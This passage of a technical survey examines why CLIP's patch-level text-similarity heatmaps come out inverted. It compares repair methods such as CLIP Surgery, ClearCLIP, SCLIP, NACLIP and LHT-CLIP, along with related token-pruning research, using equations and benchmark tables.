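The simplest way to correct an inverted map is to reverse its scores. Li and colleagues call this RCLIP (the R is for "reversed"). It replaces each rescaled score $M$ with $1-M$ and needs no training. This flips the sign of the score contrast by definition, so the change from −18.55 to 18.56 on Pascal VOC with ViT-B/16 is not new evidence. The mIoU is more informative, and it rose from 17.46 to 36.32 on Pascal VOC, from 9.80 to 24.80 on COCO, and from 27.94 to 47.38 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with one labelled class each.

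These scores depend on an unusually lenient rule for choosing cut-offs. For each image, Li and colleagues tried cut-offs in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that best fitted the true outline, so no map could score lower than one that marks the whole image. The raw maps of all five encoders scored between 17.3 and 18.0 on Pascal VOC, and this close agreement suggests that they were all near that minimum. The reversed maps scored far higher. Reversing noise only gives more noise, so the raw maps must contain information about where objects are, but with the wrong sign.

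The map may contain little information about which object is where. The evaluation tested each image only with labels for objects it contained, so a map that highlighted every prominent object regardless of the label could score well on photographs with a single subject.

The trained alternative, ECLIP (for "explainable CLIP"), is the last row of the table above. It multiplies each patch token by the attention that DINO gives that patch, and then takes the maximum of every channel over the patches:

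$$p_k=\max_i\; A_i\,x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is channel $k$ of the patch at position $i$ and $A_i$ is DINO's attention to it. The mask tells training which patches are likely to be foreground, and ECLIP drops it when making heatmaps. Classification still uses CLIP's original projections, so it is unaffected. (When Li and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on the same three million images, its recognition score on Pascal VOC was 46.8, compared with 80.3 for the original.)

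With ViT-B/16, ECLIP averaged an mIoU of 41.2 over the three datasets and RCLIP averaged 36.1. On COCO, however, RCLIP's plain reversal scored slightly higher than ECLIP, 24.8 against 23.4, even though ECLIP uses three million images and a second encoder.

### The repair in CLIP Surgery

The same four researchers and a fifth then developed CLIP Surgery, which changes how CLIP computes its patch vectors without additional training. The table shows the score contrast, in per cent, for the raw and repaired maps.

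| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | Pascal VOC 2012 | Pascal Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 → 43.28 | −27.88 → 44.60 | −14.02 → 32.44 | −19.17 → 33.80 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 → 43.22 | −23.48 → 44.07 | −9.90 → 32.21 | −17.31 → 35.50 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 → 36.72 | −24.06 → 41.15 | −17.68 → 32.90 | −21.02 → 31.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 → 36.50 | −19.86 → 41.64 | −16.73 → 34.32 | −23.37 → 35.43 |
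| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 → 28.25 | −24.42 → 34.89 | −20.26 → 28.11 | −27.51 → 32.54 |

All twenty raw contrasts are negative and all twenty repaired ones are positive. The Pascal Context column helps test whether raw maps favor the background, because that dataset's classes include surfaces such as grass and sky, which are the background in most photographs. If the raw map simply scored such regions higher, the word "grass" would get a correct map, and classes like it would pull the average up towards zero. The average is closer to zero than on the other datasets for the two ResNets, but not much closer for the vision transformers. This suggests that the raw map often scores a region low when the text names it, even if the region is grass. This is only an inference, because the published averages don't separate objects from surfaces.

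CLIP Surgery makes three changes. The first concerns attention. Li and colleagues argue that training never supervised CLIP's query-key comparisons locally, so these link patches with different content. CLIP Surgery compares values with values instead:

$$y_i=\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j(s\,v_i\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$ and $s$ is the layer's scaling factor. A patch now draws mostly on itself and on patches with similar values. MaskCLIP, in which each patch keeps only its own value, is the limiting case.

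The second change is a parallel path. Swapping the attention in several layers would change the input of every later layer, so CLIP Surgery lets the original network run untouched and collects the new attention outputs on the side. If $x_i$ is the original network's input to layer $i$ and $f_i$ is that layer's value-value attention with its output projection, the new patch tokens are

$$\hat x = x_d+\sum_{i\ge d} f_i(x_i)$$

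The default starting layer $d$ is 7. The sum leaves out the feed-forward layers, which Li and colleagues believe are harmful. The third change is a subtraction applied to the scores.

Li and colleagues applied CLIP's final projection to the output of every attention and feed-forward step, then measured the result's cosine similarity to the text embeddings of the classes in the image. Attention outputs were mostly closer to the text than feed-forward outputs. The last feed-forward layer had an average cosine of 0.123, well below the final embedding's cosine with classes *absent* from the image. They conclude that feed-forward layers push features towards the wrong labels. But they measured the class token, whereas the heatmap depends on the patches. They also measured each update in isolation, and an update that points away from the text can still improve the sum of the updates, for example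 by cancelling an unwanted component.

### How attention could invert a map

Linking patches with different content should blur a map, but blurring alone moves the contrast between object and background towards zero without making it negative. Suppose a patch's new content comes entirely from attention, and that in a photo of a dog, values from dog patches score 1 for "dog" and values from background patches score 0. A patch's score is then the share of its attention that falls on dog patches. For the map to be inverted, background patches must on average place a larger share of their attention on dog patches than dog patches do.

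Li and colleagues measured this share for one patch per image, the one with the highest score on the map. Few images had a large share on the object with the original attention, but most did with value-value attention. The paper doesn't make clear which map supplied the patch, and the interpretation depends on it. If it was the raw map, the patch probably lay on the background, and its high "dog" score could not have come from attending to the dog, which would count against the explanation. If it was the repaired map, the patch lay on the dog and attended mostly elsewhere, as the explanation requires, but we would still need the same measurement for background patches.

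Interventions get around this problem, because they show what happens to the map when a part of the computation changes. Li and colleagues report several for ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context:

| Version | Score contrast (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, no parallel path | −7.73 |
| Several layers, with the parallel path | 32.30 |
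| Parallel path, attention outputs only | 34.32 |
| Parallel path, feed-forward outputs only | −4.28 |

The second row is the most useful for identifying the cause. Changing only the last layer's attention weights raised the contrast by almost 46 points, so the patch tokens entering that layer must already contain enough information to locate the named class. The layer's residual connection and feed-forward step were also unchanged, so in this encoder neither is enough to invert the map without the original attention. This bears on Lan and colleagues' explanation, which attributes much of the problem to the residual connection, but the ablation doesn't include ViT-L/14, where that connection contributes much more.

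The score in the fifth row equals that of the complete method, which includes the subtraction. In a separate test, the changes to attention and layers reached 31.15 without the subtraction and 34.32 with it. All the modified rows therefore probably include the subtraction, while the first row does not, so some of the 46 points may come from the subtraction. Still, the architectural changes can make the map favor the foreground on their own, since they reached 31.15 without the subtraction.

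The third row shows that most of the gain disappears without the parallel path, because each modified layer then passes on a kind of vector that later layers did not receive in training. Extending the path to earlier layers makes little difference. On COCO, the contrast varied by only 0.42 points across starting layers 1 to 10, so the last few layers supply nearly all of the benefit.

The evidence that the feed-forward layers cause the inversion looks weak here. Leaving them out of the parallel path gained only 2 points, from 32.30 to 34.32. A path made of feed-forward outputs alone localized badly, but its contrast of −4.28 was much less negative than unmodified CLIP's −16.73. The layers may just contribute little to the map.

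The ablation doesn't show whether the original attention harms the map by linking *inconsistent semantic regions*, as Li and colleagues put it, or in some other way. Their evidence for that explanation is the attention measurement, which is correlational. Value-value attention also makes two changes at once, removing the original mixing and averaging over similar patches instead. Another row in the table, in which each patch attends only to itself, would have separated the harm of the original mixing from the benefit of the new averaging.

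Another comparison in the paper suggests that the pooled score depends on the right part of the image. Li and colleagues ran two older explanation methods, partial LRP and Bi-Modal, which trace the pooled score back into the unmodified network. With ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC, their maps had contrasts of 8.88 and 6.76, far below CLIP Surgery's 41.64, but both methods had positive contrasts on all four datasets. Both rely on approximations, but positive contrasts are what we would expect if CLIP recognizes the dog mainly from the part of the image that shows it, while its final patch tokens score the background higher. TraceCLIP later measured the patches' contributions directly.

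CLIP Surgery is still used to make heatmaps. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) chose it in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* to study models that turn geographic coordinates into vectors. They considered Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, too prone to highlighting the background in CLIP. They considered ECLIP less practical because it requires extra training.

### The empty string and the shared part of the map

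Even maps with the right sign have bright specks in irrelevant places. To test whether these specks depend on the word, Li and colleagues compared the patches with the text encoder's embedding of an empty string, which consists only of the markers for the start and end of a text. The resulting map closely resembled the maps for real class names, including the specks. On Pascal Context, the maps of classes present in the image were also closer to the empty-string map than to a blank one, measured by total absolute difference.

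Li and colleagues attribute this to redundant features. CLIP learns a huge number of categories, each of which uses only a few features, and the remaining features add the same noise to every map. More simply, CLIP's text embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, as the concept phrases of Ozdemir and colleagues did, so any two share a large component. That component adds the same pattern to every map, and the empty string's embedding probably contains much of it too.

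CLIP Surgery's third change subtracts it. The published version multiplies each patch vector by each text embedding channel by channel, averages the products over the classes, subtracts the average and adds up the channels. Because all of these steps are linear in the text embedding, they reduce to a change of direction:

$$S_{ic}=z_i\cdot t_c-z_i\cdot\bar t=z_i\cdot(t_c-\bar t),\qquad \bar t=\frac1N\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,t_{c'}$$

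Here $z_i$ is the normalized patch vector, $t_c$ is the text embedding of class $c$, and $N$ is the number of classes. Li and colleagues give a larger weight $w_{c'}$ to classes that score highly against the pooled embedding, because they noticed that prominent classes also show up in the maps of other classes. With equal weights, this is almost the subtraction that Ozdemir and colleagues use. When there is only one text and no list of classes, the empty string's embedding replaces $\bar t$.

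The amount subtracted, $z_i\cdot\bar t$, depends on the patch but not on the class. At any one patch, every class loses the same amount, so the class with the highest score stays the same and the segmentation can't change. Within the map of one class, on the other hand, different patches lose different amounts, so the map can change a lot. In the following made-up example, with equal weights, the average score is 0.18 on the dog patch and 0.27 on the lawn patch:

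| | Dog patch | Lawn patch |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Score for "grass" | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| "Dog" after subtraction | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| "Grass" after subtraction | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Before the subtraction, the "dog" map is wrongly higher on the lawn (0.24) than on the dog (0.20). After the subtraction, it is higher on the dog. The segmentation is perfect in both versions, because "dog" scores higher than "grass" on the dog and lower on the lawn.

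A heatmap can therefore be inverted even when segmentation is perfect, and a pattern shared by all classes could in principle cause the whole inversion. But a shared pattern doesn't affect segmentation, and raw CLIP maps still segment badly, so some of the damage must differ from class to class. We don't know how much of the inversion the shared pattern explains, because CLIP Surgery doesn't report the contrast of a raw map with only the subtraction applied. When applied on top of the architectural changes, the subtraction added 3 points.

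For segmentation, CLIP Surgery uses only the architectural changes. It scored 29.3 on Pascal Context, 21.9 on COCO-Stuff and 31.4 on Cityscapes. Li and colleagues ran MaskCLIP with the same settings, without its refinements, and got 22.4, 15.3 and 22.7. Averaging over patches with similar values, together with the extra layers, adds roughly 7 to 9 points over the value path alone.

The pooled embedding also contains the shared component. When Li and colleagues applied the subtraction there to predict which classes an image contains, mean average precision rose from 47.1 to 52.6 on Pascal Context and from 35.6 to 47.2 on NUS-Wide, a collection of web photographs. Mean average precision depends on how images rank against one another, and an offset that varies from image to image disturbs that ranking, just as an offset that varies from patch to patch disturbs a heatmap.

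### Similarity reversal in token pruning

In 2026, the inversion also turned up in research on making large vision-language models faster. These models answer questions about pictures, and they often use CLIP as their image encoder and pass its patch tokens to a language model. A common version passes on 576 tokens per image. Processing them is slow, so researchers look for ways to discard most of them, and keeping the patches most similar to the user's text seems an obvious choice.

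Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, found that this choice discards what the text describes. They used RefCOCO, a dataset that pairs outlined objects with phrases such as "the player in green", and ranked all 576 patches of CLIP's ViT-L/14 by similarity to the phrase. Patches mostly on the object tended to rank near the bottom. The same happened with MetaCLIP, which follows CLIP's recipe with more and better data, and with SigLIP, which uses a different training objective. Lee and Choi cite neither ECLIP nor CLIP Surgery, so they appear to have rediscovered the effect independently, with longer phrases and newer encoders.

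Lee and Choi offer two explanations. One is that training aligns only the class token with the end-of-text token, so the training signal that reaches a patch is proportional to the attention it gets from the class token. They argue that patches on the object get little attention, so they receive a weak signal and stay far from the text. This reasoning applies to the values that the class token collects, but the raw map comes from the final layer's patch outputs, which receive no training signal at all, as *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) points out. We would also expect a missing signal to produce weak or erratic similarity, but the observed similarity is reliably low on the object.

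Lee and Choi's other explanation is that the text embedding contains too little meaning, which makes the reversal worse. They infer this from the last layer of the text encoder, where the end token gives 68% of its attention to the start token and only 14% to the words that describe the object. Yet CLIP classifies and retrieves images with this same embedding, so the meaning must enter somewhere, possibly in earlier layers. The attention measurement does fit well with the empty-string test. An embedding that draws mainly on the start token should resemble the embedding of an empty string, which has almost nothing else in it, and all maps would then share a pattern. It is still unclear why that pattern would be brighter on the background.

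Their pruning method keeps the *least* similar patches and adds some that contribute strongly to the class token. The ablation shows how much the reversed similarity is worth. Its scores measure the overlap between the true object and the region the full system finds, averaged over budgets of 29, 58, 144 and 288 patches:

| Patches kept | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the text | 52.7 |
| Random | 65.0 |
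| Least similar to the text | 66.1 |
| Least similar, plus strong contributors to the class token | 68.9 |

Keeping the most similar patches scores over 12 points lower than keeping random ones, while keeping the least similar patches scores only 1 point higher. This is good evidence that high similarity is misleading, but weak evidence that low similarity locates the object precisely. However, random patches have an advantage in this test because they also cover the surroundings, and the system needs some context to draw the object's boundary. A separate image encoder also processes the whole image and helps draw the outline, which reduces the effect of patch choice.

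Oh and Kim (2026), in *AnchorPrune*, took the idea directly from ECLIP. Their method first reserves a small set of patches that should matter for the question and then fills the remaining budget with patches that are informative and unlike those already chosen. For models built on CLIP, it picks the first set by negated similarity. They compared the two signs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used vision-language model, leaving the rest of the method unchanged:

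| Patches kept | Similarity | MME | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | – | 1509.1 | 58.3 | 85.8 |
| 64 | Raw | 1355.8 | 56.0 | 80.2 |
| 64 | Negated | 1420.2 | 56.1 | 85.8 |
| 32 | Raw | 1245.4 | 53.7 | 74.2 |
| 32 | Negated | 1394.7 | 54.2 | 85.3 |

With 32 patches, negation almost restores the full score on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there. It also helps a lot on MME, a broad test of perception, but makes little difference on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image. These scores measure answers to questions, and Oh and Kim didn't measure how many of the reserved patches lay on the relevant object. Their comparison also leaves out randomly reserved patches, which Lee and Choi's results suggest might have scored close to the negated version.

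Oh and Kim claim only that negated similarity is a useful signal for the CLIP models they tested, and they say they don't regard raw CLIP similarity as universally inverted. For Qwen2.5-VL, which has no matching CLIP text encoder, they compare image tokens with the words of the question in the language model's input space and keep the ordinary sign. They didn't try the negated sign on that model.

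## SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP: changing which patches attend to each other

CLIP Surgery corrected the inverted map by having each patch attend to patches with similar values, whereas in MaskCLIP each patch attends only to itself. Several later methods follow CLIP Surgery and differ mainly in how they choose the patches to average over. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of averaging in a pipeline without the last layer's residual connection or feed-forward network. Averaging values over patches with similar queries, instead of using each patch's value alone, raised the average mIoU over the five datasets without a background class from 26.3 to 37.5.

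### Why averaging removes speckle

A single patch is often ambiguous. A patch of brown fur could belong to a dog, a cat or a rug, so a method that labels each patch on its own makes scattered mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect that a patch attending only to itself relies too much on low-level features.

Suppose that in a photo of a dog, the dog's patches would score 1 for "dog" and the background patches 0, if not for random errors of typical size $\sigma$ that are independent from patch to patch. Each patch now takes the average of $m$ patches, a fraction $f$ of which lie in the wrong region. The gap between dog and background shrinks to $1-2f$, but the errors shrink to $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so the gap relative to the errors is

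$$\frac{(1-2f)\sqrt m}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=1$, patches read alone have a ratio of 1. Averaging over 25 patches, 10% of them in the wrong region, raises it to 4. If half of them lie in the wrong region, the gap is zero however many patches there are, and beyond half the map is inverted. Good weights therefore take in many patches but stay within one region. (Errors that a whole region shares don't average out.)

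CLIP's own weights do this badly. Wang and colleagues plotted the last layer's attention for several patches in each image, and the plots looked much alike. If the weights were identical for all patches, attention would add the same vector to every patch, and any differences between patches would have to come through the residual connection and the feed-forward network. Wang and colleagues also noticed that plain CLIP often names the right things but swaps their places, as in one photo where it labelled a flamingo as water and the water as flamingo.

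Simple changes to the original attention weights have limited success. On Pascal Context, limiting each patch's attention to a window three patches wide scored 25.5, slightly below the 26.4 that Wang and colleagues list for MaskCLIP. A window of five scored 18.3. Sharpening the attention until each patch attended only to its top-scoring patch lowered the score from 13.3 to 5.7.

### Four sets of attention weights

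SCLIP, ClearCLIP, NACLIP and GEM all keep CLIP's trained value path and replace the weights with self-correlation attention, which compares like with like. Let $x_j$, $q_j$ and $k_j$ be the token, query and key at position $j$, $V$ the value path, and $d$ the length of a query. SCLIP adds two sets of weights together:

$$y_i=x_i+\sum_j\Big[\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(\tfrac{q_i\cdot q_j}{\sqrt d}\Big)+\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(\tfrac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big]V x_j$$

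The result then goes through the feed-forward network as usual. ClearCLIP uses only the query-query weights by default, and drops both the residual term and the feed-forward network:

$$y_i=\sum_j\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(\tfrac{q_i\cdot q_j}{\sqrt d}\Big)V x_j$$

NACLIP, by Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz, compares keys and favours nearby patches with a Gaussian kernel, as Zohra, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026). In outline, its weights are

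$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(\tfrac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+g_{ij}\Big),\qquad g_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\tfrac{\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on the grid and $\sigma$ is now the width of the neighbourhood. A distant patch can still get a large weight if its key is similar enough.

GEM comes from Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues, in *Grounding Everything*. It runs the comparison twice. If $p_i$ is the query at position $i$, scaled to length one, GEM first replaces it with an average over similar queries and then uses the averaged queries to weight the values $v_j$:

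$$p_i'=\operatorname{normalize}\Big(\sum_j\operatorname{softmax}_j\big(p_i\cdot p_j/\tau\big)\,p_j\Big),\qquad o_i=\sum_j\operatorname{softmax}_j\big(p_i'\cdot p_j'/\tau\big)\,v_j$$

The temperature $\tau$ is $\sqrt d$ divided by the average norm of the tokens. GEM does the same with keys and with values, then averages the three outputs. It collects the results from several layers on a parallel path like CLIP Surgery's.

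Bousselham and colleagues describe this as clustering, because each round pulls similar vectors closer together. In their test on 20 random vectors, more rounds or a higher temperature produced fewer, larger clusters. They also argue that CLIP's projections help by bringing tokens closer together, since none of them increases distances. This argument seems less convincing, because scaling every projected vector to length one cancels any uniform shrinking.

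The choice of projection makes surprisingly little difference. On Pascal Context, GEM's parallel path with a single comparison and no scaling scored 30.5 with values, 30.8 with queries and 31.0 with keys, and the full method scored 32.3. Wang and colleagues went further and replaced CLIP's query and key matrices with random ones:

| Projection used to compare patches | Pascal Context | COCO-Stuff |
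|---|---|---|
| One random matrix | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| None (tokens compared directly) | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| CLIP's query matrix | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP's query and key matrices (SCLIP) | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Matrix trained on 64 labelled images | 34.7 | 22.6 |

A random matrix roughly preserves which tokens are similar, so most of the benefit must come from similarities already present when the tokens enter the last layer.

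### The case against the residual connection

Lan and colleagues, who developed ClearCLIP, argue that the noise comes mainly from the last layer's residual connection. They split the layer's output before the feed-forward network into the attention output and the residual content, then segmented COCO-Stuff with each. With ViT-B/16, the attention output alone scored 11.6 and the residual content 0.01, while CLIP's ordinary patch features, which combine them, scored 4.4. Scores also rose when they kept the residual connection but multiplied the attention output by increasing factors.

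Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different test. They averaged the patch vectors inside each labelled box in COCO and checked whether the nearest text embedding was for the right category. Adding the residual content to the attention output lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 15.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 37.9% to 9.9% for ViT-L/14.

Lan and colleagues trace the problem to a few channels with very large values. In CLIP, the largest values in the residual content grow with depth to nearly 90 times their size in early layers, while in DINO they stay about the same. If the same few channels have very large values in every patch, the patch vectors point in nearly the same direction, and cosine similarity can't separate them well.

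We can write such a patch vector as $b+r_i$, where $b$ is the shared part and $r_i$ is particular to the patch. Apart from normalization, its score for class $c$ is

$$w_c\cdot(b+r_i)=w_c\cdot b+w_c\cdot r_i$$

The term $w_c\cdot b$ is the same at every patch, so it doesn't change which patches score highest in the heatmap for one class. Shared channels alone therefore can't explain inverted heatmaps. But the term favors some classes over others at every patch, which can ruin a segmentation. The pattern that CLIP Surgery subtracts has the opposite effect, changing heatmaps but not segmentations.

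However, the residual connection also affects heatmaps. Liu and colleagues' In–Out Gap, which is negative for an inverted map, was 0.091 for ViT-B/16's attention output, −0.013 for the residual input to the layer, and −0.043 for their sum. Adding the two maps could hardly make the gap more negative than either part, so the normalization that CLIP applies before scoring is probably involved. For example, if object patches have longer residual vectors, normalization shrinks their attention output more.

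Lan and colleagues conclude that the residual features lack local information, which can't be literally true. The last layer computes its attention output from the same tokens that the residual connection carries, so any local information in that output must already be in the tokens. A score near zero only means that comparing the tokens directly with text doesn't reveal it.

The residual connection is also not clearly the *main* cause in the smaller model. Lan and colleagues' averages for ViT-B/16 over the five datasets allow a direct comparison with attention:

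| Last layer's attention | Residual and feed-forward kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original (query-key) | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone adds about 15 points, and together they add 25. The right-hand column also helps answer whether the original attention is harmful or just unhelpful, which CLIP Surgery's ablation left open. Without the residual connection and the feed-forward network, the original weights scored 27.6, about the same as the 26.3 that Liu and colleagues reported for the values alone. In their box tests, the original attention output located objects much better than the values did, with a pointing accuracy of 48.9% against 21.8%. The original mixing therefore seems to do little harm by itself, and most of the gain from self-correlation comes from better averaging.

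SCLIP keeps the residual connection and still scored 35.2 when Lan and colleagues ran it, well above the 27.3 for query-query weights with the same connection. They point out that SCLIP's two sets of weights sum to two instead of one, which roughly doubles the attention output relative to the residual content. Wang and colleagues' own results don't fit this explanation well, because their query-only version scored 33.5 on Pascal Context, against 24.9 for Lan and colleagues' equivalent. One possible reason is that the query-only version also used a total weight of two, although the published formula for a single matrix gives a total of one.

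### The gap between model sizes

With the original attention, Zohra and colleagues removed parts of the last layer one at a time. These are their scores on Pascal Context:

| Removed from the last layer | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.11 | 3.91 |
| Feed-forward network | 8.46 | 4.38 |
| Residual connection | 16.45 | 5.67 |
| Both | 21.28 | 21.19 |

Removing the residual connection alone provides most of the gain in ViT-B/16 but has almost no effect in ViT-L/14 unless the feed-forward network is also removed. Lan and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that without the residual content, the feed-forward network receives an input unlike those it was trained on, so its output is unreliable. In the last row, ViT-L/14 fully catches up with ViT-B/16. Its attention output is about as informative as the smaller model's, but the rest of the layer was obscuring that information.

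The published methods differ in the same way. The next table gives their average mIoU over the five datasets. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) lists the individual scores that make up NACLIP's average for ViT-L/14.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| SCLIP | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |
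| NACLIP | 38.2 | 36.2 |

SCLIP loses 13.5 points on the larger model and ClearCLIP loses 3. On ViT-B/16, the three methods are too close to rank with confidence. SCLIP's score of 37.1 benefits from reworded class names. Without them, Lan and colleagues got the 35.2 mentioned above. NACLIP's lead over ClearCLIP comes from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, where NACLIP scores 35.5 and ClearCLIP scores 30.0. On the other four datasets, ClearCLIP is slightly ahead on average.

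Removing the residual connection doesn't work for every model. When Zhou, Jiang and Zhu applied ClearCLIP's changes to SigLIP, the average score fell from 22.1 to 2.3. They attribute the drop to SigLIP's output stage, which is an attention-pooling module instead of CLIP's linear projection. That module is designed for complete patch tokens and doesn't work with the attention output alone.

### Borrowing similarity from DINO

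If good averaging is so valuable, the weights needn't come from CLIP. CLIP-DINOiser, the method of Wysoczańska and colleagues, averages MaskCLIP's patch vectors $F_q$ with weights from DINO:

$$F_p^{+}=\frac{\sum_q A_{pq}\,F_q}{\sum_q A_{pq}}$$

Here $A_{pq}$ is the cosine similarity between the value vectors of patches $p$ and $q$ in DINO's last attention layer, set to zero below a threshold. ProxyCLIP, by the group behind ClearCLIP, also takes patch-to-patch similarity from models such as DINO and keeps CLIP's content.

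DINO was trained without text, so its similarities can indicate that two patches show the same thing, but not that they show a dog. Wysoczańska and colleagues gained about 10 points on Pascal Context by using these similarities, and that gain must come from better grouping of patches. CLIP's final patches therefore lack reliable grouping as well as meaning.

The small convolutional layer that replaces DINO in the final system takes its input from layer 10 of CLIP's 12, so the grouping information is still available there. But the small layer was trained to imitate DINO, so its success doesn't show that CLIP itself uses this information. Wysoczańska and colleagues trained a second small layer to separate foreground from background by imitating FOUND, an object finder built on DINO. They use this second layer only when "background" is one of the candidate labels.

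### Where CLIP loses its grouping

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu measured how grouping changes from layer to layer. Their measure, visual discriminability, is how well the cosine similarity of two patch vectors predicts whether the patches have the same label. For comparison, they measured how well each layer's patches match the right class name after passing directly through the last layer's value path.

In both encoders, discriminability rises through the early layers and then drops sharply over the two layers before the last in ViT-B/16 and the seven before the last in ViT-L/14. The match with text keeps improving, but only slightly in those late layers. The longer decline in the larger model offers another explanation for its lower scores, and changes to the last layer can't address it.

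Some attention heads separate classes much better than others. For ViT-B/16, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu picked the best ten of the 144 heads, all from layers 4 to 9. In the later layers, nearly all patches attend to a few high-norm patches, which makes the other patches more alike. The vectors of these high-norm patches are almost identical across positions, layers and images, with cosine similarities above 0.98. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu think they act mainly as a constant offset that helps CLIP match images with text.

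LHT-CLIP (for layer, head and token) has a repair for each level. Before the last layer, it replaces each high-norm patch with the average of its neighbours. In the late layers before the last, it multiplies the residual content by 1.1 and the attention and feed-forward outputs by 0.9. It also averages patches that are similar according to the selected heads. The table shows the results of adding each repair separately to SCLIP's attention without the residual connection or feed-forward network, averaged over four tests (two versions of Pascal Context, COCO-Stuff and ADE20K).

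| Repair | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Replace high-norm patches | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Strengthen the residual content | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Average with the selected heads | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Replacing the high-norm patches helps least, which suggests they are a small part of the problem. However, they are replaced too late to undo their influence on earlier layers, and replacing them earlier lowered the scores.

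LHT-CLIP strengthens the residual connection before the last layer, where it preserves the grouping that middle layers have built. ClearCLIP removes the connection in the last layer, where it would add content that was never in text coordinates.

Adding LHT-CLIP to ClearCLIP raised its average over eight benchmarks from 39.2 to 42.7 on ViT-B/16 and from 34.9 to 42.7 on ViT-L/14, closing the gap between the two models. A cruder method, which skips layers 20 to 23 of ViT-L/14 by feeding layer 19's output directly into layer 24, scored 40.8 when combined with the other two repairs. So those four layers are mostly unnecessary for segmentation.

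LHT-CLIP requires no training, but Zhou, Jiang and Zhu chose its heads and settings using 1,000 labelled training images from Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, which are also among the benchmarks. The same settings also worked on the other datasets and on SigLIP, where the average rose from 22.1 to 26.9.

### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every patch some weight, however irrelevant it is. An image 448 pixels wide has 784 patches in ViT-B/16, so many tiny weights can add up to a large share. In July 2026, Zohra and colleagues tested whether this tail contributes to the noise. They replaced softmax with entmax, a function that cuts low scores to exactly zero:

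$$p_j=\big[(\alpha-1)z_j-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $z_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$, negative brackets count as zero, and $\tau$ is the cut-off that makes the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. They used $\alpha=1.2$ in the last layer and left the rest of that layer intact. On Pascal Context, this gave:

| Attention | ViT-B/16: softmax | ViT-B/16: entmax | ViT-L/14: softmax | ViT-L/14: entmax |
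|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 8.11 | 10.28 | 3.91 | 7.31 |
| Query-query | 21.77 | 27.77 | 4.45 | 11.47 |
| Key-key | 18.86 | 21.04 | 2.78 | 5.75 |
| Value-value | 28.43 | 27.02 | 16.33 | 20.23 |

Entmax helps in every row except value-value attention on ViT-B/16. Zohra and colleagues found that attention in that case already falls mostly on patches of the right class, so setting the smallest weights to zero removes useful attention. They report that the gain from entmax grows with the share of attention that falls on patches of other classes.

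It matters which weights entmax removes. On Pascal VOC with the original attention, removing the same number of weights at random left the score at 13.4, while entmax raised it to 21.8. Sharpening softmax raised it to 19.4. Entmax also helped in a test where the model had to pick the right caption for a region from eleven that differed in a colour, material or similar detail. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. Query-query attention on ViT-B/16 scored 10.0% with softmax and 17.5% with entmax.

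Entmax may help partly because it counteracts the residual connection. Averaging many dissimilar vectors gives a short vector, which has little effect when added to the residual content. Entmax makes the average longer by setting the smallest attention weights to zero. If so, it should help less once the residual connection is gone. With the original attention on ViT-B/16, removing the residual connection and the feed-forward network cut entmax's gain from 9.9 points to 4.4 on Pascal VOC, and from 2.2 to 0.5 on Pascal Context. But on ADE20K the gain grew from 0.4 to 1.3, so this can't be the whole explanation.

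### Does a better map explain the original model?

These methods produce maps that match outlines drawn by people, but an explanation of CLIP should show what CLIP did. CLIP discards the last layer's patch outputs, so the new patch vectors play no part in its predictions. A good map made from them shows that the frozen network contains enough information to locate the dog, but it doesn't show that CLIP recognized the dog from those patches.

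LHT-CLIP departs further from the original model because it changes the tokens that enter the last layer. CLIP-DINOiser's training adds information from another network about what counts as an object. Even SCLIP's grouping depends little on CLIP's trained attention, as the results with random matrices show.

Averaging can also hide the evidence CLIP used, which an explanation should show. Suppose CLIP recognizes a car almost entirely from one wheel. The wheel's patch scores 1 for "car", and the car's eight other patches score 0.1 each. Averaging over the whole car gives all nine patches a score of 0.2. The segmentation improves because the entire car now stands out evenly from the road, but the map no longer shows that the wheel was decisive. Showing that would require the patch contributions, which none of these methods uses in its map.

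## TraceCLIP: measuring what each patch adds to the pooled embedding

Patch contributions could show whether CLIP recognized a car from its wheel. Computing them requires only the values from an ordinary run of the unmodified network, because attention and residual connections build the class token by adding vectors.

### Splitting the class token into terms

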